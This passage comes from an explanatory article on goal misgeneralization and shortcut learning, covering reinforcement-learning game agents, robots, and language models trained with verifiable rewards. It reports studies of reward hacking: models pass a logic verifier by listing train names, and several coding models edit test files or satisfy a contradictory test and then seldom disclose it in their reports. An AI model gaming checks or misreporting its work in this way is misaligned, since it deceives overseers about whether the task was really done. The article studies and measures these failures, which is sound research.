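In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, a second variation helps narrow down why the agents failed. The PPO agents scored 31 on the ordinary game and about 8 when all the cars stood still, but they scored 39 in another version where the cars stop at the edge. They still crossed the road when they could, so they probably didn't have some other goal. They may have learned to wait for a nearby car to move on, which would leave them stuck when the cars are parked. IMPALA scored 35 with all the cars stopped, so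 the chicken can get across in that version.

### What the Pong agent wants

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong shortcut as goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball. But the fault may lie in the agent's perception rather than its goal. It could be trying to return the ball, as intended, while using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is.

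It is hard to think of a test that would distinguish an agent that wants to line up with the opposing paddle from one that takes the paddle as a sign of where the ball is. If the tester holds the opposing paddle at the top of the screen, both agents will move to the top and lose points. An agent that can no longer play coherently would also lose points, but detailed records of its movements could at least rule out this last possibility by showing that its paddle reliably matches the opponent's height.

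Whether the agent's goal is wrong or its skill is broken may not matter much for retraining. The new agents learned lazy-enemy Pong without difficulty, so training on levels where the opponent's paddle no longer tracks the ball would probably correct either fault. The distinction matters more for predicting what the agent will do in other situations. If its goal were to be level with its opponent, we would expect it to do so even in games with no ball, and these experiments provide no evidence of that.

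### When an agent just gets stuck

DistShift is a small gridworld where the agent starts in the top left corner and must reach a goal in the top right without stepping into a strip of lava. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) uses it in a case study called "Detecting Goal Misgeneralization", with an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The tree helps because it shows which squares the agent checks before it moves.

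However, an agent that fails in an altered level shows goal misgeneralization only if it finds its way around the new obstacles to some other place, such as the old corner. An agent that simply gets stuck shows a capability failure, even if its tree never refers to the goal. Such a tree explains why the agent has trouble when the layout changes, but it isn't enough to show goal misgeneralization.

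The standard version of DistShift can't show whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. It moves the lava between training and test but leaves the goal in the top right corner, so "reach the goal" and "reach the top right corner" still lead to the same square. An agent that fails to get there has lost a skill, whichever of the two goals it learned. Testing its goal would require moving the goal square and leaving the lava in place.

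### Classifying a failure

The same agent can fail in both ways, so it is best to classify episodes before classifying agents. These checks are ordered from the simplest explanation to the most demanding.

1. **Can this kind of agent succeed in the altered level?** Train a few new agents on it. If they fail too, as in Kangaroo, the old agent's failure reveals little about what it learned.
2. **Does the training reward pay for the unwanted behaviour?** If it pays more than the intended behaviour, correct the reward before anything else.
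3. **Does the agent still fail when the goals agree?** Keep the change, but put the goal where the proxy also leads to it. If the agent still fails, some skill is broken, possibly the recognition of objects. Testing the skills one at a time will help to find it.
4. **Does the agent reach something else instead?** Move the goal away from the proxy, write down what each rival goal predicts, and look at the routes. If the agent reliably reaches the outcome that one rival predicts, from several starting points and around unfamiliar obstacles, it shows goal misgeneralization. A strong preference combined with short episodes is evidence of this kind, as is a set of choices that fits a coherent ranking.
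5. **Do two descriptions still fit?** Then record only that the agent depends on the factor, as with the paddle in Pong. The factor can go into the randomization for the next round of training in any case.

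## Do perturbation tests work on language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Perturbation tests work on language models, but sometimes the tester has to change how an answer is checked instead of what the model sees. For a language model, the observation is the text or video it receives, the actions are the words it writes, and a level is a single task, such as a maths problem. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and the model gets a reward if the answer passes. Most experiments below use GRPO, an algorithm that has the model answer the same question several times and makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

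The factors include the names of objects, the order of the answer options, a label at the top of the prompt, the tools on offer, and the frames of a video. Changing a word without changing anything else is hard because words carry meaning. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), researchers renamed the agents' tools but kept the tasks and rewards the same. Several reviewers checked that each new name was as clear as the old one and made the task neither easier nor harder. The old names returned an error, so the agents couldn't fall back on them. These agents had learned by imitating recorded runs. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also do worse when queries and tool sets change, according to *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), though they fail in different ways from agents trained by imitation.

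### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. A model gets descriptions of trains, is told which go east and which go west, and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car", but a model can also just write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west".

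The usual verifier checks only that an answer gives every train the right direction, so it accepts both. The new test checks the answer again on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name but keeps its colour and other attributes.

| Answer | Original: train0 (red car) goes east, train1 (blue car) goes west | Copy: t1 (red car) goes east, t2 (blue car) goes west |
|---|---|---|
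| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 goes east, train1 goes west | Passes | Fails, because t1 is not on the list |

To pass, an answer $H$ must cover all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. The renaming $\Phi$ gives each object in the original task $\mathcal{T}$ its own new name, which produces the copy $\mathcal{T}^{\Phi}$. $H$ is a shortcut if it passes on $\mathcal{T}$ but fails on $\mathcal{T}^{\Phi}$.

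The tester has to rename the trains after the model has answered. If the tester renamed them first, a model that lists trains could list the new names and pass again, so an ordinary perturbation test would miss this shortcut. The method also needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

Some shortcuts were harder to spot. GPT-5 once wrote a rule that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, which it listed by name. The rule looks general, but it fails on the copy because the cars have new names too.

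Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of complexity. The eight models that had not trained with verifiable rewards produced no shortcuts. (For OpenAI's models, the researchers had to presume how the training was done.) GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. (The paper's detailed counts add up to 83, 41 and 459.)

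The small model GPT-5 Nano accounts for 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the detailed counts. Without it, there are 4 shortcuts in the easier levels and 128 in the harder ones, so the effect of difficulty remains. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 Nano found a real rule in only 3 per cent of tasks and used a shortcut in 184 of 250. The usual verifier would have scored it at about 77 per cent.

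Reasoning effort has a less regular effect on two other models than on GPT-5-mini. The researchers' undated *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* lists 70, 368 and 325 shortcuts for GPT-5 Nano at low, medium and high effort, and 4, 57 and 11 for GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

Helff and colleagues describe the shortcut as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. However, two such models, the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3, produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained this way for longer, produced 13. The comparison with the other models is also imperfect, partly because only about half of the answers from the three Ministral models were valid logic, which gave them fewer chances to pass either check.

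A training experiment provides better evidence of the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7B OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the usual verifier and the other using a verifier that checks answers on the renamed task. In the first run, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The usual score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Training with the renamed-task verifier therefore prevented the shortcut, at least in this one run. The researchers did not test whether it can correct a model that has already learned to list trains.

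### A flawed reward or a misleading cue

The train shortcut differs from the CoinRun agent's habit of running right. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent lost reward when the coin moved. The usual train verifier gives full reward for a list of trains no matter how the tester changes the task. The model is more like the Kangaroo agents that punched monkeys, because it does what earns reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in how its work is scored, and it needs a different test and remedy from goal misgeneralization.

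| | Flawed reward | Correct reward with a correlated cue |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The verifier accepts a list of trains | The right option is always A in training |
| When the task changes | The shortcut still earns full reward | The shortcut loses reward once the cue and the right answer come apart |
| Test | Check the same answer with a better verifier | Move or remove the cue and let the model answer again |
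| Remedy | Correct the verifier | Vary the cue in training |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, created both problems on purpose. In one set of maths questions, each question's number was also its answer. In another, the questions were normal but the verifier accepted any answer divisible by 5. The researchers tested for the first shortcut by removing the question number and asking again, and for the second by scoring the same answer with a sound verifier.

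Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a closer counterpart to the coin experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on a version in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. They then shuffled the options for the test. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the questions right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67 per cent right. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy despite the biased training.

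Unlike game agents, language models often write out their reasoning, which helps testers tell whether a wrong answer comes from a wrong goal or a broken skill. One model correctly worked out that the difference between two prices was $2, which was option D, and then answered A. A second language model, used as a judge, classified 66 per cent of the biased Qwen2.5-3B models' responses as sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice. A stricter check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure at 19 per cent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in many cases the model could still do the maths.

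Mishra and colleagues also asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 42 of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Without swapping the options, a tester might have concluded that the training had changed the model's values. This result comes from a single prompt, but the preference for A also appeared in questions on subjects such as biology and management. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A for about 84 per cent of those questions.

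### Cues that trigger a tool

A misleading cue can change how a model reaches an answer without changing the answer. In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues experimented with Qwen2.5-7B, which could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to every question of one type. The cues for factual questions included a label resembling a web index entry and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. The cues for maths problems included a Python notebook header.

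They then gave the trained model each maths problem with and without the search cue and measured

$$\Delta_{\text{search}} = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem, cue}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem}).$$

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model trained with the web-index label searched the web 40.1 per cent of the time when it saw the label and 0.9 per cent when it did not. For models trained without a cue, the label changed the search rate by less than 2 percentage points. The model could ignore the search results and still solve the problem, so its accuracy was similar with the label (83.0 per cent) and without it (84.4 per cent), and a tester who looked only at the answers would have missed the shortcut.

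Code-like cues on maths problems did not cause a similar rise in needless Python calls on factual questions. During training, accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but barely changed on maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model ties a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The meaning of the cue also seems to matter, since code-like cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. But factual search was the only task the model learned well, so the experiments can't separate skill from other differences between searching and coding.

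Yang and colleagues also used the instruction about answer tags as the cue and varied how often it appeared with the search task. DeepMath, in the second column, is a harder set of maths problems.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
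| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The model relied on the cue when the correlation was 80 per cent or higher, and the effect had nearly disappeared at 70 per cent. A cue can therefore mislead a model even when a fifth of the training examples contradict it. The exact threshold is much less certain, because each row comes from one training run of only 30 steps, with one cue and one model. Some of the sharp drop could be due to chance.

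The reward scored the answers correctly but ignored the tool calls, so a needless search carried no penalty as long as the answer was right. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call that a second language model judged unnecessary. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3 per cent or less, with or without the cue. A model that had stopped searching altogether would get the same result, so these tests don't show whether the retrained model still searched when it needed to.

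### Shuffled video frames

A model that answers questions about videos can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tracked this behavior during the training of Qwen3-VL-8B. The test had 640 five-option multiple-choice questions about the order of events. The model answered each question twice, once with the normal video and once with its frames in random order. Xu took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model wasn't using the order of the frames.

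For the first 16 training steps, about 75 to 78 per cent of the answers stayed the same. The share then rose to about 91 per cent, mostly between steps 16 and 24, and a second seed gave almost the same curve. Xu describes the model as genuinely sensitive to the video before the rise. That description is generous, because three quarters of its answers were already unaffected. Some of those questions may be answerable from single frames, but there is no human baseline to show how many.

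Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h.$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for the right format. The last term, $h$, is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first three result columns give Xu's figures after training had settled, and the last column is the difference between the second and third.

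| $\lambda$ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Correct on the normal video | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

The penalty made the model more sensitive to shuffling, but accuracy fell by up to 27 points. Xu argues that the lost accuracy had come from guessing. The formula suggests another explanation. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer in the right format that survives shuffling earns $1 - 1 = 0$, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the model does better by getting such a question wrong. The last column, the best evidence that the model uses the order of events, rises by only 13 points.

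The penalty also uses the same kind of shuffling as the test. A model could avoid the penalty and pass the test by noticing that the frames are out of order and picking a different option, without following the events any better.

The penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers most when it began early. Xu applied it for 50 steps, starting from three points in the original training. The share fell to 60 per cent when the penalty began before the rise, but only to about 74 to 78 per cent when it began during the rise. It stayed between about 78 and 88 per cent when the penalty began afterwards. The penalty may still work after the share has risen, though, because in the longer run with $\lambda = 1$ from the start, the share climbed to about 89 per cent before falling to 67.

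In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR* (October 2026), Liang, Ou and colleagues designed a clearer test. They replaced the key part of a video with a generated clip that made the original answer wrong, and added "None of the above" as the correct option. A model that guesses from the text now gives a wrong answer, whereas in Xu's test an unchanged answer could still be right. During standard training, models became more likely to choose the original answer.

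Liang and colleagues also tried a different remedy. They compared the model's word choices on the normal video with its choices on a disturbed one, and used the difference to adjust how strongly each word was reinforced. Unlike Xu's penalty, this never makes a wrong answer more rewarding than a right one. The model became less likely to choose the old answer, even though training used shuffled frames and the test used replaced clips. Accuracy on six video benchmarks also rose for both the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. The method includes a second change to the training, so disturbing the videos accounts for only part of this gain.

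### Results for newer models

Many of the models in these studies, including GPT-5-mini, the GPT-4 models and Qwen2.5, now have successors. On the train leaderboard, GPT-5.4 Mini, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 all used no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks. The Gemini model found a real rule in 80.8 per cent of the tasks, about the same as GPT-5-mini at high effort, which used 83 shortcuts. A model can therefore do well on this benchmark without shortcuts. It isn't clear why the newer models avoid them. Their developers may have changed the verifiers, the training tasks or something else.

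Other kinds of shortcut persist in more recent models. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. An episode counted as cheating if the model edited the test file or wrote code that passed the contradictory test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent.

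The researchers then perturbed the instructions by adding one sentence, which said that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. With this change, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes, so they were able to write honest solutions. The original instructions told the models to follow the specification but also said that a task was accepted only when all tests passed, so some models may have taken the tests as the real requirement.

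Unclear instructions don't explain why the models often failed to report the problem. The three models that cheated identified the contradiction in their reasoning in 95 per cent of episodes, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27 per cent. The experiment can't show whether training rewards caused the cheating, because the companies' training methods are not public. Its results also apply outside a test only if the models act the same way there, which is doubtful for agents that can recognise a test.

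## How much does randomizing an exposed factor help?

After a test exposes a factor, the next step in the loop is to vary it in training. Experiments from 2022 suggest that a little variation can be enough, but the amount needed depends on the environment and on how the designer spreads the variation.

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place. Random placement in 2 per cent of training levels, or 2,000 in a pool of 100,000, made the agents much better at going after a moved coin, and higher shares helped further. The researchers tested no share between zero and 2 per cent, so a smaller one might also have worked.

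Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Although this range was narrow, the coin was often short of the end of the level. Possible positions were 10 per cent of the level apart, so the range contained three equally likely positions, and only one was at the end.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the range in the maze experiment, with a worse result. Agents did better as the top-right region that could hold the cheese grew from 1 to 16 squares on a side, but they kept using location until the region was quite large.

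| Experiment | Training levels with the goal away from its usual spot | Where the goal could be | Result when the goal could be anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | About 2% | Anywhere reachable | Much better than with a fixed coin |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | About two thirds | Last fifth of the level | Agent collects coins anywhere |
| Maze with a 5×5 region | Most | Top-right 5×5 squares | Agent still misses the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where the paths diverge |

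The share of altered levels therefore can't explain the differences by itself. In the maze, the cheese was always near the top right corner, though usually not exactly in it. An agent could go there first, look for the cheese, and lose almost nothing. In the 2 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, the coin could be anywhere, so an agent couldn't safely rely on any one region.

This doesn't explain why a narrow range was enough for the coin. One likely reason is that the CoinRun picture scrolls with the player, so a coin near the end of a level looks much like a coin halfway along. The maze picture shows the whole maze at once, which lets the network associate the cheese with one part of the image. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also used different training algorithms and networks, so the amounts aren't directly comparable.

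### Why an imperfect proxy can survive

It may seem that a single level in which the proxy fails should be enough to rule it out. But training only pushes against a proxy in proportion to what it costs. If a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing levels, and pursuing the proxy loses an average reward of $c$ in each of them, the average loss over all levels is

$$\text{loss} = \alpha c.$$

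Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so $c$ is at most 1 and the loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops short of the best possible policy, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that always pursues the proxy is good enough for training to stop there.

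The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun with coins placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels, an agent that only ran right would lose at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level on average, and probably about half of that, since it would touch many coins by accident. Training still removed most of the problem. Perhaps the correction was easy to learn, because an agent can keep running right and add a detour whenever a coin comes into view. In gridworlds tested in 2025, the same kind of training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10 per cent of the total in two environments and 1 per cent in a third, as a later section describes.

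The cost $c$ matters as much as the share, because counterexamples are less effective when the reward doesn't penalize the shortcut. The reward didn't penalize the cue-following language model for needless web searches, which may help explain why its shortcut survived when a fifth of the cued questions contradicted it.

An agent may also learn a proxy first if it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent signs of progress, and then have little to gain by switching to the intended goal. The shield-gathering agent of Shah and colleagues had little to gain because hoarding shields was rarely a mistake in its training episodes of 25 steps. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps regularly outlived the monsters. They behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

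### Probing many factors cheaply

A test often exposes several factors, and varying all of them may take too much work. Most of the research on which ones to vary concerns robots trained by imitation, where a person or a program has to demonstrate the task under each new condition. These robots copy actions and receive no reward, so the studies show how to restore a robot's success at the task, but not whether it had learned a wrong goal.

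The first problem is to find the harmful factors without running the robot under every condition. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted the damage from edited photographs. Their method has four steps:

1. Take pictures from the start of ordinary episodes and use an image generator to change one factor, such as the colour of the light. A second model discards edits that don't match the instruction.
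2. Feed each edited picture to the policy and record its internal representation, a list of numbers inside the network.
3. Measure how far this representation is from those of the most similar training pictures, and flag the picture if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary pictures flagged equals the robot's ordinary failure rate.
4. Predict the success rate under the changed factor as 1 minus the share of edited pictures flagged.

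The researchers checked the predictions for 12 changes and two policies in more than 500 robot trials. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, and the predicted rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.8 and 0.7. Some effects were hard to guess. Changing the table's height cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

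Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they had predicted the worst performance: blue light, a blue background and the changed table height. After further training, success in those conditions was two to seven times as high as before. It also rose two- to fivefold under other lights and backgrounds where they had collected no new data. But they didn't compare this with collecting the same amount of data in other conditions, so the result doesn't show that these three were the best choice.

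The method misses anything a picture doesn't show, such as an object's weight. It would probably also miss the CoinRun proxy, because it detects conditions that are unfamiliar to the policy, and an agent can pursue a proxy in conditions that seem familiar. A network that ignores the coin may represent a level in much the same way wherever the coin is, so the detector would find nothing unusual and predict success.

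### Factored scaling curves

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate how much each factor would repay further data. They start with a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, in which a part $\mathcal{D}_i$ varies factor $i$. For each factor, they remove $\mathcal{D}_i$, add it back in steps, train a new policy at each step, and measure that policy's success over all the target conditions. This requires no new demonstrations. They then fit a power law to the results,

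$$f_i(n) = 1 - \frac{a}{(n + m_i)^{b}},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations that vary factor $i$, $m_i$ is the number of other demonstrations, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. If $n_i$ demonstrations already vary factor $i$ and the budget allows $K$ new ones, the expected gain per new demonstration is

$$P_i = \frac{f_i(n_i + K) - f_i(n_i)}{K}.$$

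The tester can spend the whole budget on the factor with the highest $P_i$ or divide it in proportion to $P_i$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has 150 demonstrations, of which 30 vary the lighting and 30 vary the camera position. Its overall success rate is 50 per cent. The rate would be 40 per cent without the lighting demonstrations and 48 per cent without the camera demonstrations. Fitting the power law to these points gives the following predictions for 100 new demonstrations.

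| Factor | Success without its data | Success now | Predicted with 100 more | Share of a proportional budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 40% | 50% | 67% | 80 |
| Camera position | 48% | 50% | 54% | 20 |

According to the curves, lighting is the better choice for new data because the existing lighting data raised overall success more than the camera data did. If the robot did far worse with a moved camera than under new lighting, a tester who looked only at those two scores would collect only camera data.

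In their main experiments, Zha and colleagues grouped factors into pairs, drew one curve for each pair, and gave the whole budget to the pair with the steepest curve. The table shows success in simulation after 100 new demonstrations. "Greedy" means giving the whole budget to the factor with the lowest test score.

| Task and factors varied | Steepest curve | Equal split | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
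| Pick and place, visual | 64.4% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Peg insertion, visual | 45.3% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Peg insertion, visual and spatial | 57.9% | 49.5% | 52.7% |
| Pulling a cube with a tool, visual | 83.5% | 56.6% | 83.1% |
| Pulling a cube with a tool, visual and spatial | 83.4% | 78.5% | 62.5% |
| **Average** | **66.9%** | **55.4%** | **58.5%** |

With only 20 new demonstrations, the averages were 54.9 per cent for the steepest curve, 48.1 for an equal split and 50.8 for greedy. Two of the table's five rows account for most of the average lead over greedy. The comparison also favours the curves somewhat, because the researchers chose pairs and the single steepest curve after comparing alternatives on these same tasks. With one curve per factor, the method did worse than an equal split on the visual version of the cube task (53.0 against 56.6 per cent).

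On real robots, the largest lead over the other methods was 26 points, in a pick-and-place task. Each policy had 20 trials there, so the standard error of such a difference could be as high as 16 points.

The advantage can disappear when the starting dataset is larger. In a peg-insertion task that began with 480 demonstrations instead of 240, splitting the budget equally did slightly better than following the steepest curve after 20 new demonstrations (68.5 against 67.1 per cent) and clearly better after 500 (63.0 against 56.5). Zha and colleagues think the favoured factors had already reached their limit. After 100 new demonstrations, dividing the budget in proportion to the predicted gains reached 72.4 per cent, against 62.3 for following the steepest curve. Re-estimating the curves after each batch would be a natural precaution.

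Producing the curves takes a lot of training and testing. Even with pairs, five factors required 12 trained policies, each tested in 3,000 simulated trials. A faster version skips the trials and instead measures how similar the policy's representations of training and target pictures are, much as predictive red teaming does. It worked about as well on average in the three simulated tasks where the researchers compared the two.

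### Why the worst score can mislead

A low score shows where an agent fails but not whether more data would help, because some conditions are simply hard. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Scale Up Strategically*, which studies which words in an instruction robots rely on. They trained robots on pairings such as blue stars and red cups, then asked for a blue cup when only the blue star and the red cup were present. All six models followed colour more often than object type, and most relied least on size.

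Qi and colleagues then collected demonstrations that kept a neglected factor fixed while varying the dominant one, along with other combinations. This usually worked better than random collection with the same budget. But when one model had to learn both verbs and sizes, it succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for random collection. They attribute this to size being hard to judge because it depends on comparing objects.

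Training data from one condition can also improve performance in others, and a score for a single condition doesn't measure this. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a robot arm on setting a cup upright, scored from 0 to 3. They compared adding demonstrations at settings where they had observed failures with adding them at settings where a statistical model confidently predicted the lowest scores. The predicted settings started lower (0.23 against 0.50), but training on them raised the average over all settings by less (0.45 against 0.61). The chosen settings improved by similar amounts under both methods, so the difference came mainly from settings that neither method had chosen.

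In a second task, scored from 0 to 6, the robot did worst with a low table and the camera on the right, averaging 1.00. After training on the observed failures, its average in this condition rose by 0.36 points. With a high table and the camera in the same position, its average rose by 1.85 points, from 3.83. Each task had only one such comparison, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### What randomization costs

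Varying more factors makes the task harder to learn. The simulated robot hand in *CausalWorld* learned no useful skill when every factor varied from the start. Even a smaller change can do harm. Liao and colleagues found that performance fell at a few settings after they added demonstrations for other settings. This is another reason to repeat the original tests after retraining, and to check ordinary skill as well as the goal.

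The designer must also be able to specify the right behaviour in the new levels. This is easy for a moved coin, but a designer who added yellow gems and red lines to the yellow-line maze would have to decide which of them earns reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward in distinguishing levels is reliable, and acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such unusual cases.

Randomizing a factor can also hurt performance, because some proxies are useful. Langosco and colleagues cite an earlier observation that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese from a fork in the maze, and in real use the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time. A mouse that has learned this picks the correct side first in 90 per cent of mazes. A mouse trained with the cheese on either side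 equally often has no reason to prefer the left, so it picks correctly half the time. If both mice can see the cheese, the second is at no disadvantage.

This favors randomizing only a small share of levels where that is enough. When the coin is placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels, running right remains a good way to search when no coin is in view, and the agent still gains by turning aside when one appears. However, the rule "run right and take any coin in view" would fail if the coin were behind the starting point. A later section discusses such replacement shortcuts.

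Another option is to vary how reliable the cue is and let the agent learn when to use it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. Removing partners from training would have taken away a good source of information. The agent's developers instead suggested training with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to follow selectively. In this task, it could do that by no longer following a partner after the first penalty.

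## How can an algorithm search for environments that expose failures?

In most of the tests so far, a person guessed which factor an agent might be tracking and then changed it. An algorithm can do part of this work by trying many levels and keeping those on which the agent does badly. The simplest searches test an agent that has finished training. Others run during training, and the agent then trains on the levels they find.

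### Searching against a trained agent

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for mazes in which navigation agents fail. The agents navigated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and matched human performance on average. The search changed the structure of the mazes to lower the agents' reward and found surprisingly simple mazes in which agents never reached the goal. Other agents, including some with very different networks, also failed in these mazes, so the cause may be something the agents shared, such as their training mazes.

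*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search for mazes that expose failures needed only the reward measured in each maze, and no gradients from the network. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high chance of failure.

Random testing is slow when failures are rare. To be reasonably confident that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 episodes, a tester has to run at least 100,000 episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 training episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran another 300,000 random episodes would still have about a 6.5 per cent chance of seeing no falls.

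Their solution was to learn from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. The search works as follows:

1. During training, record the starting condition of each episode, how far training had got, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a given start.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random and run the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
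4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

The predictor can overestimate how often the final agent fails and still be useful, as long as it ranks the starting conditions correctly. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents per task. In the driving task, a failure was any collision with a wall.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
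|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

On the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. A cruder method, which repeated the starts that had caused falls in training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no failures in one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starts.

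The failure rate among levels picked by a search is far higher than the ordinary rate. To recover the ordinary rate, Uesato and colleagues weighted each outcome:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent failed from start $x_i$, $p$ is the ordinary probability of that start, and $q$ is its probability under the search. For the humanoid, this took 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence. Random testing took 510,000.

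The method would probably miss the CoinRun proxy, for two reasons. It draws its starting conditions from the training distribution, in which the coin never moves. It also relies on the final agent failing in ways similar to less-trained versions of it, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A half-trained CoinRun agent presumably dies in pits, so a predictor trained on its failures would direct the search towards pits.

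### Why the lowest score is a bad target

A search for the lowest score works only if the agent could succeed in every level on offer. Otherwise the search can simply wall off the goal. The alternative is to search for high regret, the shortfall from the best possible return:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is again the return that a policy can expect in a level. Take three mazes in which reaching the goal earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

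| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered: the goal is down a straight corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
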